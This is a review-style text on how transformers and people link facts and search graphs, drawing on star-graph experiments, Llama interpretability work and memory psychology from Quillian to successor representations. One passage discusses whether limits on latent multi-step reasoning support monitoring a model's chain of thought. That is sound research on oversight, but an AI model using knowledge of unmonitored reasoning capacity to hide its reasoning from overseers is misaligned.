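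These experiments also made the task easier than it is for ordinary language models, because they left out the *causal mask* that restricts attention to earlier positions. With the mask, if a prompt lists A → B before B → C, the model can't add C to A's set at the position of the first link, because that position can't attend to the second link. Ye and colleagues also left out the mask, as did Ma and Sojoudi in their look-ahead construction. Saparov and colleagues trained some models with the standard design, and these also had more difficulty as the graphs grew.

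### Finding a method and carrying it out

Bachmann and Nagarajan reported that transformers failed completely on the star graphs described earlier, where a model has to choose the branch that leads to the goal. Mamba, an architecture without attention, also failed. But models succeeded when trained to write the path backwards from the goal, and sometimes when trained to predict the whole path without seeing its earlier points. The failure therefore came from how the models learned to predict the next token.

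Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, ruled out the Clever Hans cheat by asking only for the first point on the right branch. Each model trained on branches of a single length, m, which Xu and colleagues treat as the number of *latent planning steps*. Guessing is easier with fewer branches, so they converted accuracy into a skill score:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) ÷ (1 − 1/k)

Here k is the number of branches. An accuracy of 70 per cent gives a skill of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten. A model passed a depth if its skill was clearly above zero for at least one of five branch counts, so it could pass without usually getting the answer right. The language models had to answer immediately, and the researchers switched off GPT-5.4's hidden reasoning. Qwen is a family of open models from Alibaba.

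| Model | Preparation | Greatest depth passed |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-layer transformer | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen 3, 8B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen 3, 32B | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Instructions only | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Three solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

Transformers can solve some star graphs, but making them far larger adds only a few steps to the depth they can search. Extra size did much more to increase the number of branches they could handle. The small transformer couldn't handle ten branches even at a depth of three, while all the fine-tuned language models could. Giving the small transformer 32 layers instead of eight didn't get it to a depth of four, so a shortage of layers alone doesn't explain its limit.

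Models that learned the method on problems with five-step branches could use it on branches of up to eight steps, but models trained directly on six-, seven- or eight-step branches never did better than guessing. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of partial credit. A method that traces five of six steps correctly is no better at choosing a branch than a guess, so training doesn't reward partial progress. The small transformer's progress fits this explanation. It first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which amounts to guessing a branch. Then its accuracy either jumped to nearly 100 per cent or stayed at chance while it memorised the training graphs.

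The models learned the strategy easily when the researchers supplied the intermediate steps. After only about 20 training updates on written paths from the goal back towards the centre, the language models solved 20-step problems almost perfectly. The researchers also taught the small transformer to write out its steps, then gradually removed them from its training. On graphs with two branches, it ended up solving six-step problems in a single pass, twice the depth it had learned to handle by itself.

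The method that the small transformer learned also seems to work backwards from the goal. Xu and colleagues measured how much of the final token's attention to the graph went to links on the correct branch. In the runs that failed, this share was 1/k, the value expected if attention is spread evenly over k branches. In successful runs with three or more branches, it was considerably higher. Early layers attended to the goal, and later layers to points progressively closer to the centre. The researchers did not intervene on these attention patterns, but the language models' errors also suggest a backward search. When Qwen 2.5 7B was tested on longer branches than in training, 95 per cent of its errors were points on the correct branch, apparently because it had started from the goal and stopped too early.

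Tracing a branch backwards hardly counts as search. Each point on a branch has only one link leading towards the centre, so the model never has to choose between alternatives. It follows a single path, as in a two-hop question, to an answer m − 1 links from the goal. *The Depth Ceiling* is therefore better evidence of how many dependent steps a model can learn to take than of how many options it can explore. The graphs that Saparov and colleagues used are a better test of search, because their points can have several incoming links, so working backwards also involves choices.

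Those smaller models nevertheless handled lookaheads of up to 20. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the mixture of easy and hard problems in the models' training, since a model can learn one join from a short problem and then use it repeatedly on longer ones. This is plausible, and it resembles the benefit of teaching two-hop questions before three-hop ones. But the experiments differ in other ways. Saparov and colleagues used hundreds of millions of new graphs and no causal mask. The small transformer in *The Depth Ceiling* had a causal mask and saw the same 100,000 graphs up to 500 times, so it could have memorised them. Researchers would have to keep everything else the same to isolate the effect of mixing depths.

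The limit may also be less firm than the table suggests. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on only 100 problems for each type of graph. At a depth of five, it succeeded with two, three, five and ten branches but failed with four. Qwen 3 32B succeeded with four and five branches but failed with two, three and ten. Four branches shouldn't be harder than five, so chance probably affects whether a model learns the method during training, and further attempts might succeed at six steps. Xu and colleagues doubt that more data alone would be enough, because larger training sets didn't prevent the open models' failures. They couldn't fine-tune GPT-5.4, so the seven steps it managed are a minimum.

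They also argue that the ceiling strengthens the case for monitoring a model's chain of thought, as others have argued from two-hop failures. The gap between discovering a method and carrying it out weakens this argument. Developers usually train models on both easy and hard problems, and on many examples with the steps written out, which could help a model learn methods it couldn't have found from only the final answers to problems of a single depth.

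### Looking for search in Llama

The small transformers learned to search because researchers trained them to, but the two Llama 3.1 models that Eberle and colleagues examined had no special training for the task. The prompt described a small tree of rooms, and the models had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a path led from the lobby to the goal, a room called W. Neither breadth-first nor depth-first search matched the models' layers well.

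The match was poor even though the researchers counted steps as matching if they were in the right order, even with other steps between them. They also compared the pattern of similarities between rooms in each layer with the pattern in the next. From layer 4 onwards, the similarity between neighbouring layers' patterns was always above 0.95, so the pattern changed gradually, without sudden shifts that might mark separate steps.

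A second analysis tracked the model's attention. In 14 of the smaller model's 32 layers, the final token gave significantly more attention to rooms on the correct path than to those on the wrong one, while the reverse was true in only three. Early and middle layers attended mostly to pairs of linked rooms, attention to W peaked in layers 13 and 14, and attention shifted to the correct response at around layer 19. The model increasingly favoured one path, whereas an exhaustive search would have to cover both.

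The third analysis reduced the rooms' states to a map people can inspect. In the first layers, all the rooms lay close together. The lobby then moved away from the others, and W gradually separated from Q, its closest competitor on the same branch. The larger model showed the same patterns, with a sharper separation between the correct and incorrect paths. *How do LLMs Solve Multi-step Reasoning?* (Eberle, McGee and colleagues, 2025), a short account of the work on the smaller model, concludes that this model doesn't seem to rely on an accurate map of the rooms or to search it step by step.

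The evidence against a step-by-step search is reasonable for this task, but the evidence against an internal map is weaker. All three analyses only measure the model's states and attention, so they can't establish what caused the answer. The model might also store the map in a form that the similarity between two rooms doesn't capture. A model probably doesn't need the whole map to answer a yes-or-no question about a small tree, so it might not work one out here even if it could.

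The comparison with search algorithms would also have missed path-merging, because every room's set of reachable rooms grows at the same time and there is no sequence of visits to detect. On a tree two steps deep, a single join can connect the lobby to every room. That join could take place in one of the 32 layers, leaving the rest for reading the prompt and preparing the answer. The result is therefore evidence against the textbook algorithms, but not against path-merging, the method that Saparov and colleagues found in their trained models.

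A longer chain of rooms could distinguish these possibilities. A model that joins sets needs only two more joins to extend its reach from two links to eight, while a model that follows one link at a time needs six more steps. Researchers could test for this difference by finding the layers where distant rooms first become readable, and then alter one room's stored set to see whether the answer changes.

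## How do people connect two facts held in memory, and do models do the same?

Psychologists were studying how people connect facts in memory decades before language models could answer questions. Their first detailed answer was a computer program that searched for the connection. Later theories replaced the search with activation that fades, a single match against memory, chained recall, or links that form before anyone asks a question. Most of these ideas have a counterpart in the experiments on language models, but the evidence from people is different. Psychologists can't replace a concept inside a person's head, as researchers did when they replaced "spider" with "ant" in Claude, so they rely mainly on response times, errors and brain scans.

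### Two searches that meet

In the 1960s, Ross Quillian wrote a program that compared the meanings of two words. Its memory was a network of dictionary definitions, where each word in a definition was linked to that word's own definition. In *Word Concepts*, Quillian (1967) defined a word's full concept as "all the nodes that can be reached by an exhaustive tracing process", or everything in the network connected to it, however remotely.

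Given "cry" and "comfort", the program moved outwards from each word in turn. It tagged every point it reached with the word it had started from and the point it had just left. If a point already had a tag from the same word, the program didn't explore it again. If the point had a tag from the other word, the two searches had met, and the program followed the tags back to both starting points. The searches from "cry" and "comfort" met at "sad". Another part of the program put the result into rough English: to cry is to make a sad sound, and to comfort can be to make something less sad.

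The program searched breadth-first from both words, and its task was to find a path between them, because the user named no relations. Some paths ran through several definitions. For instance, the program connected "plant" to "live" by finding that a plant gets food from the air, and that food is what a being has to take in to stay alive. Quillian counted this as inference, not just retrieval, because no single definition contained the connection.

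Quillian already knew that the number of possible paths could grow quickly. If each point in a complete memory led to three others, a single word would have more than 88,000 paths of up to ten steps. His tests used the definitions of no more than twenty words at a time, and the program stopped after a set number of points, such as 400. When the searches met at a preposition, the program departed from its usual search order and immediately examined the surrounding words, where a meaningful connection was more likely. Quillian expected that larger memories might need more such guidance.

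There was little evidence that the program worked the way human memory does. Quillian planned to have people compare the same pairs of words, and to judge whether the program's sentences could reasonably have come from a person. But the program could produce plausible sentences without using the same process as people. Similarly, a correct answer from a language model doesn't show how the model found it.

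### Activation that fades

In 1975, Allan Collins and Elizabeth Loftus revised Quillian's theory. They kept the network but replaced the tags, which are either present or absent, with an amount of activation. When someone reads or thinks about a concept, it becomes active, and activation spreads to its neighbours, more along strong links than along weak ones. This *spreading activation* weakens with distance and fades with time. Koriat (1981) lists some of the findings that researchers have explained this way, including the time people take to verify how two concepts are related and their false memories of having seen a word when they had seen only related ones.

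Suppose that "lion" passes 40 per cent of its activation to "tiger", and "tiger" passes half of what it receives to "stripes". "Stripes" then receives 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, or a fifth of the original amount. In some versions of spreading activation theory, including John Anderson's, a concept also divides its activation among its links. If every concept had 50 equal links, each neighbour would receive 2 per cent of the original activation, and each of the neighbours' own neighbours would receive 0.04 per cent through any one path. Extra links therefore weaken the signal and keep the spread local, whereas in a breadth-first search they multiply the work.

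Spreading activation is not a search in the full sense, because the spread itself doesn't test anything against a goal. In Collins and Loftus's theory, a second stage does this testing by collecting evidence from the paths where activation meets until there is enough to decide.

Shalev and colleagues compare the theory of spreading activation with their finding that several countries or colours are active at once in a model's middle layers. The arithmetic matches, since activation spreading across one link of a network would add up weighted scores in the same way as their equation.

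The comparison is weaker in other respects. The weights in their equation depend on the question. For a question about the first letter of a colour, "yellow" supports "y", but the equation doesn't link it to lemons or the sun. In Collins and Loftus's theory, activation spreads from a concept along all its links, whatever the person is trying to do. The countries in Shalev's models also lose strength as the answers gain it, whereas nothing in the human theory makes a concept fade because its neighbours have become active. The process in the models looks more like following a named relation from several starting points at once.

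Shalev and colleagues also did not test whether activation flows from one concept to another. A better test would check three predictions of the theory: "lion" should make "stripes" more available inside a model even when no question connects them, "tiger" should do so more strongly, and suppressing "tiger" should weaken the effect of "lion".

Shalev and colleagues also claim that their results bring together two traditions in psychology, one that treats thought as association and another that treats it as *propositional*, meaning that people judge whether statements are true and work out what follows from them. A model that applies "the capital of" to a country is doing something more structured than free association. But the evidence doesn't show that the model judges whether anything is true, because the models activated countries and matching answers even for invented people, who have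 no real birthplace.

### From "lion" to "stripes"

The closest thing in psychology to a two-hop test is a reading experiment. People recognise "stripes" (the target) faster if they have just read "tiger" (the prime), an effect called *priming*. In *mediated priming*, the prime is a word such as "lion", which has no obvious connection with stripes except through the bridge, "tiger", which is not shown.

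In 1986, David Balota and Robert Lorch measured this effect in two tasks. In the naming task, people read the target aloud as soon as it appeared. They took an average of 575 milliseconds after an unrelated prime, 558 after a mediated one and 549 after a directly related one. Mediated primes therefore sped up naming by 17 milliseconds and directly related primes by 26. In the other task, *lexical decision*, people decided whether a string of letters was a real word. Directly related primes sped up these decisions, but mediated primes did not, as Annette de Groot had also reported.

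McNamara and Altarriba (1988), in *Depth of spreading activation revisited*, tested an explanation for the difference. If an experiment contains many obvious pairs, people may start to check whether the target is related to the prime, because only real words can be. "Stripes" isn't obviously related to "lion", so the check pushes them towards answering "not a word" and cancels the benefit of any activation. If this explanation is right, mediated priming should appear when the list contains no obvious pairs or the task discourages checking.

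Both predictions were right. The effect was 2 milliseconds when the list included obvious pairs and 21 milliseconds when it didn't. It also appeared when people had to respond to every word in a continuous stream, so that there were no clear pairs to check. In one such experiment, direct priming sped up responses by 24 milliseconds and mediated priming by 10. McNamara later reported an effect of about 10 milliseconds over three links, from "mane" through "lion" and "tiger" to "stripes".

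Spreading activation predicts the order of these effects, but they are small enough to warrant caution. The 17-millisecond effect in Balota and Lorch's naming task is about 3 per cent of the total response time. Priming also measures how readily people process a word, and participants in these experiments did not have to say what connected the two words. Completing "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" requires following the right links in the right order and then giving an answer.

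If McNamara and Altarriba's explanation of mediated priming is right, people often benefited from the relation between "lion" and "stripes" without noticing it. People may be more aware of the connecting concept when they answer a question. Shalev and colleagues expect that most people asked for the first letter of a banana's colour will notice themselves thinking "yellow", though they report no test of this. In the closest experiment on models, Claude Sonnet failed almost all two-hop questions after Anthropic removed the parts of its internal state that correspond most directly to words. In that respect its answers look more like deliberate recall than priming, but the fact that researchers can read a concept in a model doesn't show that the model is aware of it.

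In word-association tests, people given "stork" often think of "baby", but people given "baby" rarely think of "stork". Koriat nevertheless found about the same amount of priming in both directions. If activation followed only the links that such tests reveal, priming should be much stronger from "stork" to "baby". Checking for a relation could again be responsible, since his task was lexical decision. When people read the target aloud instead, "baby" helped with "stork" at gaps of less than 300 milliseconds, but not when the gap was long enough. Direction also matters in models, since Noroozizadeh's transformers had to train on each link both ways before they could connect the ends of large star graphs.

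### One match instead of two steps

Roger Ratcliff and Gail McKoon doubted that activation spreads from one concept to another. In *A Retrieval Theory of Priming in Memory* (1988), they proposed that people combine the prime and the target into a *compound cue* and compare it with memory as a whole. If the two words are associated in memory, the match is stronger and people respond faster. In their theory, the prime doesn't activate the target in advance, and "tiger" plays no part in linking "lion" to "stripes".

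This theory needs another explanation for why "lion" helps. In *Spreading activation versus compound cue accounts of priming*, McKoon and Ratcliff (1992) argued that such pairs have a weak direct relation that the usual test doesn't detect. In that test, people give the first word that comes to mind, so it misses words that rarely come first. They chose pairs such as "deer" and "grain", for which the test showed neither a direct link nor one through a third word, and found as much priming as for mediated pairs.

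In another experiment, primes were selected by how strongly they go together with the target word in a large body of text. People took 500 milliseconds to respond to a target such as "grass" after a common associate ("green"), 528 after a word that often occurs near it ("acres"), 532 after a word with a weaker connection ("plane"), and 549 after an unrelated word. The difference between the last two was not statistically reliable. The results show that a moderate direct relation can produce an effect about as large as mediated priming, which makes it a possible cause, but they don't show that it is the actual one.

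There is also evidence against it. Balota and Lorch had asked people to rate how closely the words in each pair were related, and the ratings of the mediated pairs did not correlate with how much priming each pair produced. *Mediated Priming in High-dimensional Meaning Space*, by Livesay and Burgess, reports four experiments in which mediated priming did not depend on how often the two words occurred together. But these experiments are also hard to explain by spreading activation. Only the mediated pairs that made sense in a shared context produced priming, although the other pairs also had a word in between to carry the activation.

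*The Direct Route* (Lowe and McDonald, 2000) compared people with a statistical model, far simpler than a transformer, on the same pairs of words. Using 100 million words of British English, the model recorded how strongly each prime and target was associated with 536 other words that occurred within ten words of it. Lowe and McDonald corrected these associations for chance, so that common words didn't appear related to everything, then measured how similar the prime's associations were to the target's. People should respond faster to the target when the similarity is higher.

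| | Direct ("tiger") | Mediated ("lion") | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balota and Lorch, people naming words | 549 ms | 558 ms | 575 ms |
| Livesay and Burgess, people naming words | 576 ms | 588 ms | 604 ms |
| Lowe and McDonald, similarity in the model | 0.212 | 0.164 | 0.084 |

In the model, the advantage of mediated pairs over unrelated pairs is 63 per cent as large as that of direct pairs over unrelated pairs. In people, the figure is 65 per cent in the first experiment and 57 per cent in the second. Lowe and McDonald conclude that a weak direct relation is enough to explain mediated priming, because their model contains no intermediate step.

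But "direct" is misleading here. Apart from a correction for length, the similarity of two words is a sum over all the context words c:

similarity = sum of (association of "lion" with c) × (association of "stripes" with c)

Each term is a route of two links, from "lion" to c and from c to "stripes". If both words tend to occur near "zoo" and "jungle", they will count as similar even if they never occur near each other. The model can compare them without an intermediate step because the comparison already combines many two-link routes from the text. This suggests an account between the two theories, in which the connection goes through other words but is already in place when someone reads "stripes". It would also explain why shared context mattered in Livesay and Burgess's experiments but co-occurrence did not.

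The fit is not robust, however. Livesay and Burgess had found that mediated pairs were further apart than unrelated ones in HAL, another model built from the contexts of words. Lowe and McDonald changed several features of their own model but could not explain why the two models disagreed. In some versions of their model, the differences between the three kinds of pair disappeared.

The argument over "lion" and "stripes" closely resembles the one over shortcuts in language models. Researchers could partly settle the argument about models by searching training text. Nobody can search everything a person has read and heard, but psychologists can teach people new associations.

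In a 1998 study by Hayes and Bissett, people learned that an invented word, A, went with another, B, and later that A went with a third, C. They then decided whether two strings of letters both came from the training, and were faster when the strings were B and C, even though these had never appeared together. Because the words were invented, weak associations from everyday language can't explain this result. But people may have connected B and C while learning the second pair, when seeing A again could have reminded them of B.

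### When does the link form?

Researchers study how people connect two remembered facts by testing *associative inference*. People learn that A goes with B and that B goes with C, and then have to work out that A is linked to C. For example, if you see a woman (A) walking a dog (B) one day and a man (C) walking the same dog a week later, you might infer from the shared dog that the two know each other.

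Suppose someone sees a woman with a dog, later sees the same dog with a man, and is then asked to connect the woman and the man. One account, stepwise recall, is that they make the connection when asked, by recalling the dog from the woman and then the man from the dog. The other account, *integrative encoding*, is that they make it when they learn the second fact. Seeing the dog again reminds them of the woman, so they store her together with the man and can later go straight from one to the other.

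Daphna Shohamy and Anthony Wagner (2008) found evidence in *Integrating Memories in the Human Brain* that people can link facts as they learn them. People learned that two faces went with the same scene, and that one of the faces also went with a second scene. Many then matched the other face with the second scene, though they had never seen the two together. Those who did this most reliably had shown growing activity during learning in the hippocampus, which is central to forming new memories, and in part of the midbrain. They also responded to the new combinations about as fast as to the ones they had studied, which is unexpected if the new ones need an extra step of recall.

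Dagmar Zeithamova and colleagues (2012) looked for the reminder more directly. They used different kinds of pictures so that a computer could recognise from brain activity which kind a person was thinking of. While people studied B–C, their brain activity showed traces of the kind of picture used for A, and people with stronger traces did better on the A–C questions.

Both studies compare people with one another, so a good memory could explain both why someone is reminded of A more often and why they are better at chaining recall later, without the first causing the second. Alexis Carpenter and Daniel Schacter (2017) avoided this problem by varying the order of the questions. People studied two events that shared an element, each with its own background details, and answered questions about the details either before or after they had to connect the events. Those who had just connected the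 events successfully were more likely to mix up their details, but this increase did not appear when the detail questions came first. If people had merged the events during learning, the increase should have appeared in both cases. In this task, people seem to have combined the two memories when they were asked to connect the events.

People probably link two facts sometimes when they learn the second and sometimes only when a question calls for it, depending on how well they know the first fact, whether the second reminds them of it, and whether they expect to need the connection. Models also seem to have both routes. When Claude was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it reached Austin both through Texas and directly. But linking facts during learning works differently in models. Llama could often connect two new facts if they had appeared in the same training document,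 and failed when they hadn't. People can link events they experienced separately, because seeing a dog again can remind them of the woman they first saw with it. When a model trains on "Hay was born in a city called Showing", it doesn't need to recall that Russ is married to Hay in order to predict the sentence, so there is no obvious reason for training to link Russ to the city.

The amount of practice differs even more. In experiments on associative inference, people study each pair a few times, sometimes only once. The models that Balesni and colleagues trained had seen each new fact in 30 wordings and still couldn't connect two of them without writing out the steps.

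Models come closer to people when the facts are in the prompt, which they need to read only once. But a model can return to any word of the prompt, whereas a person who has seen the dog has to rely on memory. What people learn in these experiments therefore falls between a model's two kinds of knowledge. They learn it as quickly as a model takes in a prompt, but they have to retrieve it from memory, as a model retrieves facts from its weights.

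### Using the same memory twice

The hippocampus is thought to keep memories of similar events separate so that people don't confuse them, but chained recall requires those memories to interact. Dharshan Kumaran and James McClelland (2012) proposed a computer model called REMERGE to explain how both are possible.

The model has one layer for individual items, such as the woman, the dog and the man, and another for stored pairs, such as woman–dog and dog–man. The pairs are not linked to each other. A question about the woman activates the woman–dog pair, which activates the dog in the item layer. The dog then activates the dog–man pair, which activates the man. Activation passes back and forth between the two layers until it settles, so the model can reach items that it could not reach in a single pass.

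The pairs also compete. If the competition is strong, the pair that best matches the question suppresses the others, so the model recalls the woman with her dog precisely but doesn't recall the man. If the competition is weaker, both pairs can remain active and the model connects the woman to the man, but it recalls each event less exactly.

REMERGE links nothing in advance but can still respond quickly to new combinations, so a fast answer doesn't prove that a person had already stored the connection. Brain scans give some support for a loop like REMERGE's, in which what people retrieve goes back into the hippocampus as new input. Raphael Koster and colleagues (2018) found signs of this by scanning people at a resolution high enough to separate the layers through which information enters and leaves the hippocampus.

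REMERGE resembles a looped transformer, which can also use a stored fact more than once. An ordinary transformer may recall Lennon too late to look up his wife. REMERGE avoids this problem because it can use any stored pair at any time. The back-patching that Biran and colleagues tried was a crude way of adding such a loop to an ordinary transformer.

But a loop alone isn't enough. In REMERGE, the same unit represents the dog whether someone sees it or recalls it, so anything the model has stored about the dog applies in both cases. Kumaran and McClelland built this shared unit into REMERGE, but transformers have to learn one, and Fu's looped model often didn't. The comparison suggests that mixing in the embedding of the bridge entity's name worked so well because it gave the model the shared unit it lacked.

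Another difference is that people can vary how long they spend on a question. They can keep thinking about it, try another cue, and notice when they can't recall anything. REMERGE captures part of this, because activation can take more or fewer rounds to settle. A forward pass through an ordinary transformer always runs through the same number of layers.

### Storing several steps in advance

Linking at the time of learning has a precise mathematical form, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993 for systems that learn from rewards. A system could store only what follows each state, and work out longer sequences when it needs them. Or it could store how good each state has turned out to be, and ignore the sequence altogether. Dayan's *successor representation* is a compromise. For each state, it stores how much the system can expect to visit every other state later on, with distant visits counting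 for less:

M = I + γT + γ²T² + γ³T³ + …

T is a table of the probabilities of moving from one state to another in one step. I stands for the starting state, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly later visits lose weight.

Imagine two corridors. Room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, and room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6. With γ at 0.5, the stored predictions for the two starting rooms are:

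room 1: 0.5 for room 3, and 0.25 for room 5

room 2: 0.5 for room 4, and 0.25 for room 6

If there is £10 in room 5 and £1 in room 6, room 1 is worth 0.25 × 10 = £2.50 and room 2 is worth 0.25 × 1 = £0.25. This calculation doesn't require tracing the corridors. If someone swaps the two amounts, the same multiplication gives the new values, and room 2 becomes the better choice.

Now suppose the money stays where it was but someone swaps the last two doors, so that room 3 leads to room 6 and room 4 to room 5. A person who discovers this by starting in rooms 3 and 4 will update the predictions for those rooms. They haven't been back to room 1, so they will still predict that it leads to room 5 and value it at £2.50, when it is now worth £0.25. Someone who works out the route step by step when asked would get both cases right.

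Ida Momennejad and colleagues (2017) tested people on tasks with this structure in *The Successor Representation in Human Reinforcement Learning*. People adapted well when the rewards changed and less well when the connections changed, as they would if they relied on stored predictions. But many adapted to changed connections to some extent, which a successor representation alone can't explain. A mixture of stored predictions and step-by-step planning fitted the results best.

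The second case closely matches the editing test that Ju and colleagues gave to language models. After an edit moves the Olympic Games to France, a model that still places them in Asia is like a person who still expects room 1 to lead to the £10, unless the model is recalling an unedited copy of the old fact. In both experiments, the failure appears only when someone changes a middle link, so ordinary questions would not reveal it in people or models.

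Geometric memory resembles M more closely. The formula for M adds up the powers of a table of links, and Noroozizadeh's partial explanation of how transformers come to encode the shape of a whole graph also starts from repeated multiplication of such a table. If a pattern in T has a factor of λ, the same pattern in M has a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − γλ). With γ at 0.9, a factor of 1 becomes 10, while 0.5 becomes only 1.8. The broadest patterns therefore dominate in M too. This mathematical similarity isn't evidence that brains and transformers arrive at these patterns in the same way.

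A successor representation also doesn't record how two concepts are related, which a two-hop question depends on. It can store that Yoko Ono is close to "Imagine", but the piano, the year 1971 and the other Beatles are also close to it, and nothing in M distinguishes a spouse from a bandmate. The representation is therefore a better model of priming, which depends only on closeness, than of answering a question that names its relations. To answer such a question, a system would need a separate table for each relation or some way of selecting among nearby concepts.

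In 2023, Momennejad and colleagues tested eight language models, including GPT-4, using prompts based on such human experiments, in a test called CogEval. The models handled some of the simpler layouts, but on others they proposed moves between unconnected rooms or went in loops. These models are now several generations old. The prompts also described the layouts in words, so the test measured how well models use a map they have just read. It did not measure whether models store predictions in their weights, as people store them in memory after walking through the rooms.

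People have a further advantage when a link changes, because they can revise old predictions before anyone asks about them. In another experiment, Momennejad and colleagues (2018) scanned people resting after they had learned that part of a sequence had changed. Those whose brain activity suggested they were replaying earlier parts of the sequence were more likely to change their choices afterwards. A language model's weights stay the same between prompts, so a direct link from Dallas to Austin would remain until somebody retrained the model.

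## Can people and models find a link that the question does not spell out?

A two-hop question specifies the relations to follow, but someone solving a crossword, or looking for what two scientific findings have in common, also has to discover the relation. Psychologists study this with puzzles that give several starting points and ask for the concept that connects them.

### One word that fits three others

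The psychologist Sarnoff Mednick published the *Remote Associates Test* in 1962. People taking the test see three words, such as "moon", "dew" and "comb", and try to find a fourth that goes with all of them. Here the answer is "honey", as in honeymoon, honeydew and honeycomb. If each cue had 50 associates, an exhaustive search would mean listing up to 150 words and picking the one on all three lists.

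To see what people do instead, Smith, Huber and Vul (2013), in *Multiply-constrained semantic search in the Remote Associates Test*, gave 71 students two minutes for each of 25 problems and asked them to type every word they considered. The 56 who typed enough guesses to analyse solved 42 per cent of the problems on average. The researchers compared the guesses using latent semantic analysis, which gives two words a high similarity score if they tend to occur in similar texts.

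People's guesses clustered around one cue at a time. Consecutive guesses had an average similarity of 0.250 when both were closest to the same cue, and 0.142 when they were closest to different cues. Each guess also influenced the next. Even when people moved to a different cue, neighbouring guesses were more alike (0.139) than guesses further apart (0.113).

People's guesses got closer to the answer over time, but this doesn't show that they could sense their progress. When people ran out of time, their guesses had approached their last wrong word at about the same rate. If each guess is close to the one before it, the guesses will tend to approach the final word whether or not it is correct.

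Smith and colleagues separate proposing words from testing them against the cues. They suggest that the first stage adds a word's associations with the cues and the second multiplies them. Suppose "hair" has an association of 0.6 with "comb" and 0.01 with each of the other two cues, while "honey" has 0.1 with all three. Adding gives 0.62 for "hair" and 0.3 for "honey", so "hair" comes to mind first. Multiplying gives 0.00006 for "hair" and 0.001 for "honey", so "hair" fails the test and "honey" passes.

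On this account, people solve these puzzles by repeated heuristic retrieval, and testing each guess makes the process a search. Smith and colleagues studied only the guesses, not how people test them. Having to type each guess may also have made it more influential than just thinking of it would have.

A transformer has no obvious need to consider the cues one at a time. It adds up contributions to each word's score before converting the scores to probabilities, and adding scores has the effect of multiplying probabilities. If each of the three cues raised the score of "honey" a little, the model could favour "honey" in a single pass without considering "hair" first, though it would still need to have learned suitable associations.

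### Strategy or random walk?

People also have to find links on their own when they name as many animals as they can. The names come in bursts, perhaps a few pets, then some farm animals, then several African ones. *Optimal Foraging in Semantic Memory* (Hills, Jones and Todd, 2012) compares this with the way animals look for food. A bird eating berries from a bush finds them more slowly as the bush empties, and at some point it does better to fly to another.

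Ecologists have a rule for the best moment to leave, called the *marginal value theorem*. If g(t) is the number of items found after t seconds in one patch, then

average rate = g(t) ÷ (t + travel time between patches)

The forager should leave when its current rate falls to the best average it can achieve. Suppose it takes someone 6 seconds to think of a new group of animals, and the animals in it then take 2, 3, 4, 7 and 12 seconds to recall. Leaving after the second animal gives an average of 5.5 seconds per animal, leaving after the third gives 5, and leaving after the fourth gives 5.5. The best time to leave is therefore after the third, because the fourth would take 7 seconds, which is longer than the 5-second average.

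Hills and colleagues asked 141 students to name animals for three minutes, and they named 37 on average. The first animal of a new group took longer than a student's own average time, and the second took less. Times then rose again as the group ran out. For 132 of the students, the time for the last animal before a switch was not statistically different from their average. The other nine switched earlier. Students who followed the rule of switching at their average time more closely named more animals, about five more for each second closer.

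The researchers conclude that people search memory strategically. In their model, a person uses the last animal as a cue for the next, and when few animals in the group are left to name, stops using that cue and moves to another common animal. This model fitted 131 of the students better than one that never switched cues, but the improvement was small compared with how much both models improved on picking animals at random.

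Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Failing to find a reliable difference between two times doesn't show that they are equal, especially with only a few switches per student. Differences in speed may also partly explain the link between following the rule and naming more animals. Slow students have longer and probably more variable times, so they would deviate from the rule by more seconds and name fewer animals whatever strategy they used.

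In *Random Walks on Semantic Networks Can Resemble Optimal Foraging*, Abbott, Austerweil and Griffiths (2015) obtained similar patterns from a random walk, which follows no strategy. They built a network from human word associations, let the walk move along its links, and recorded each animal the first time the walk reached it. Suppose nine out of ten links from any pet lead to another pet. The walk will then stay among the pets for about ten steps on average. It reaches new pets quickly at first, then keeps returning to those already recorded, and eventually leaves by chance. The recorded names therefore come in a burst, followed by a slowdown and a pause.

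In *Hidden Processes in Structural Representations*, Jones, Hills and Todd (2015) replied that the network may already contain the effects of the process it is supposed to explain, because it was built from word associations, which people produce by retrieving words from memory. Hills and colleagues had instead used similarities that a program learned from Wikipedia. *Simple Search Algorithms on Semantic Networks Learned from Language Use* (2016) answered part of this objection with a network learned from speech addressed to children. A random walk on that network could also reproduce the human pattern.

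These results show that the same sequence of answers can come from a clever process on a simple memory structure or a simple process on a rich one, so they don't prove that people walk through memory at random. The same problem arises with transformers that store a star graph geometrically. To tell the explanations apart, researchers need to change the structure and the process separately, which is easier in a model than in a person.

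### Branches that people don't explore

Planning is a more deliberate kind of search, and people cut it short too. In the 2012 paper *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Quentin Huys and colleagues had people learn a small network of places, with two possible moves from each. Each move gained or lost a fixed amount of money, and people had to plan sequences of several moves to earn as much as possible. There are 256 possible sequences of eight moves.

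People tended to stop considering a sequence once it reached a large loss, even when later gains would have more than made up for it. Researchers call this *pruning*. If one of the two opening moves carries a large loss, pruning removes 128 of the 256 sequences. This saves a lot of work, but people abandon the branch before they can find out whether it was worth exploring.

So even when people plan ahead, they explore only some branches. They use a cue to choose which ones, much as they use one word at a time to come up with guesses.

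### New links in a memorised graph

In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) designed small tasks to test whether a language model can find a new link among facts stored in its weights when the prompt names neither of the things being linked. The tasks were inspired by wordplay such as the riddle "What shoes do spies wear?", whose answer is "sneakers". Inventing the riddle requires finding two words that aren't usually connected but are both related to a third.

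In the simplest task, *sibling discovery*, a hidden graph has parents, each linked to its own children. The model sees examples that consist of two children followed by their parent. It must then produce new triplets of the same kind without a prompt that describes the graph. In *triangle discovery*, it must produce three points that are all linked to one another. The score rewards only answers that are valid, different from each other and absent from the training data:

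creativity = distinct, valid, new answers ÷ all answers

A model that produces 1,000 triplets scores 25 per cent if 600 are copies of training examples, 100 are invalid, and the remaining 300 include 250 distinct new ones.

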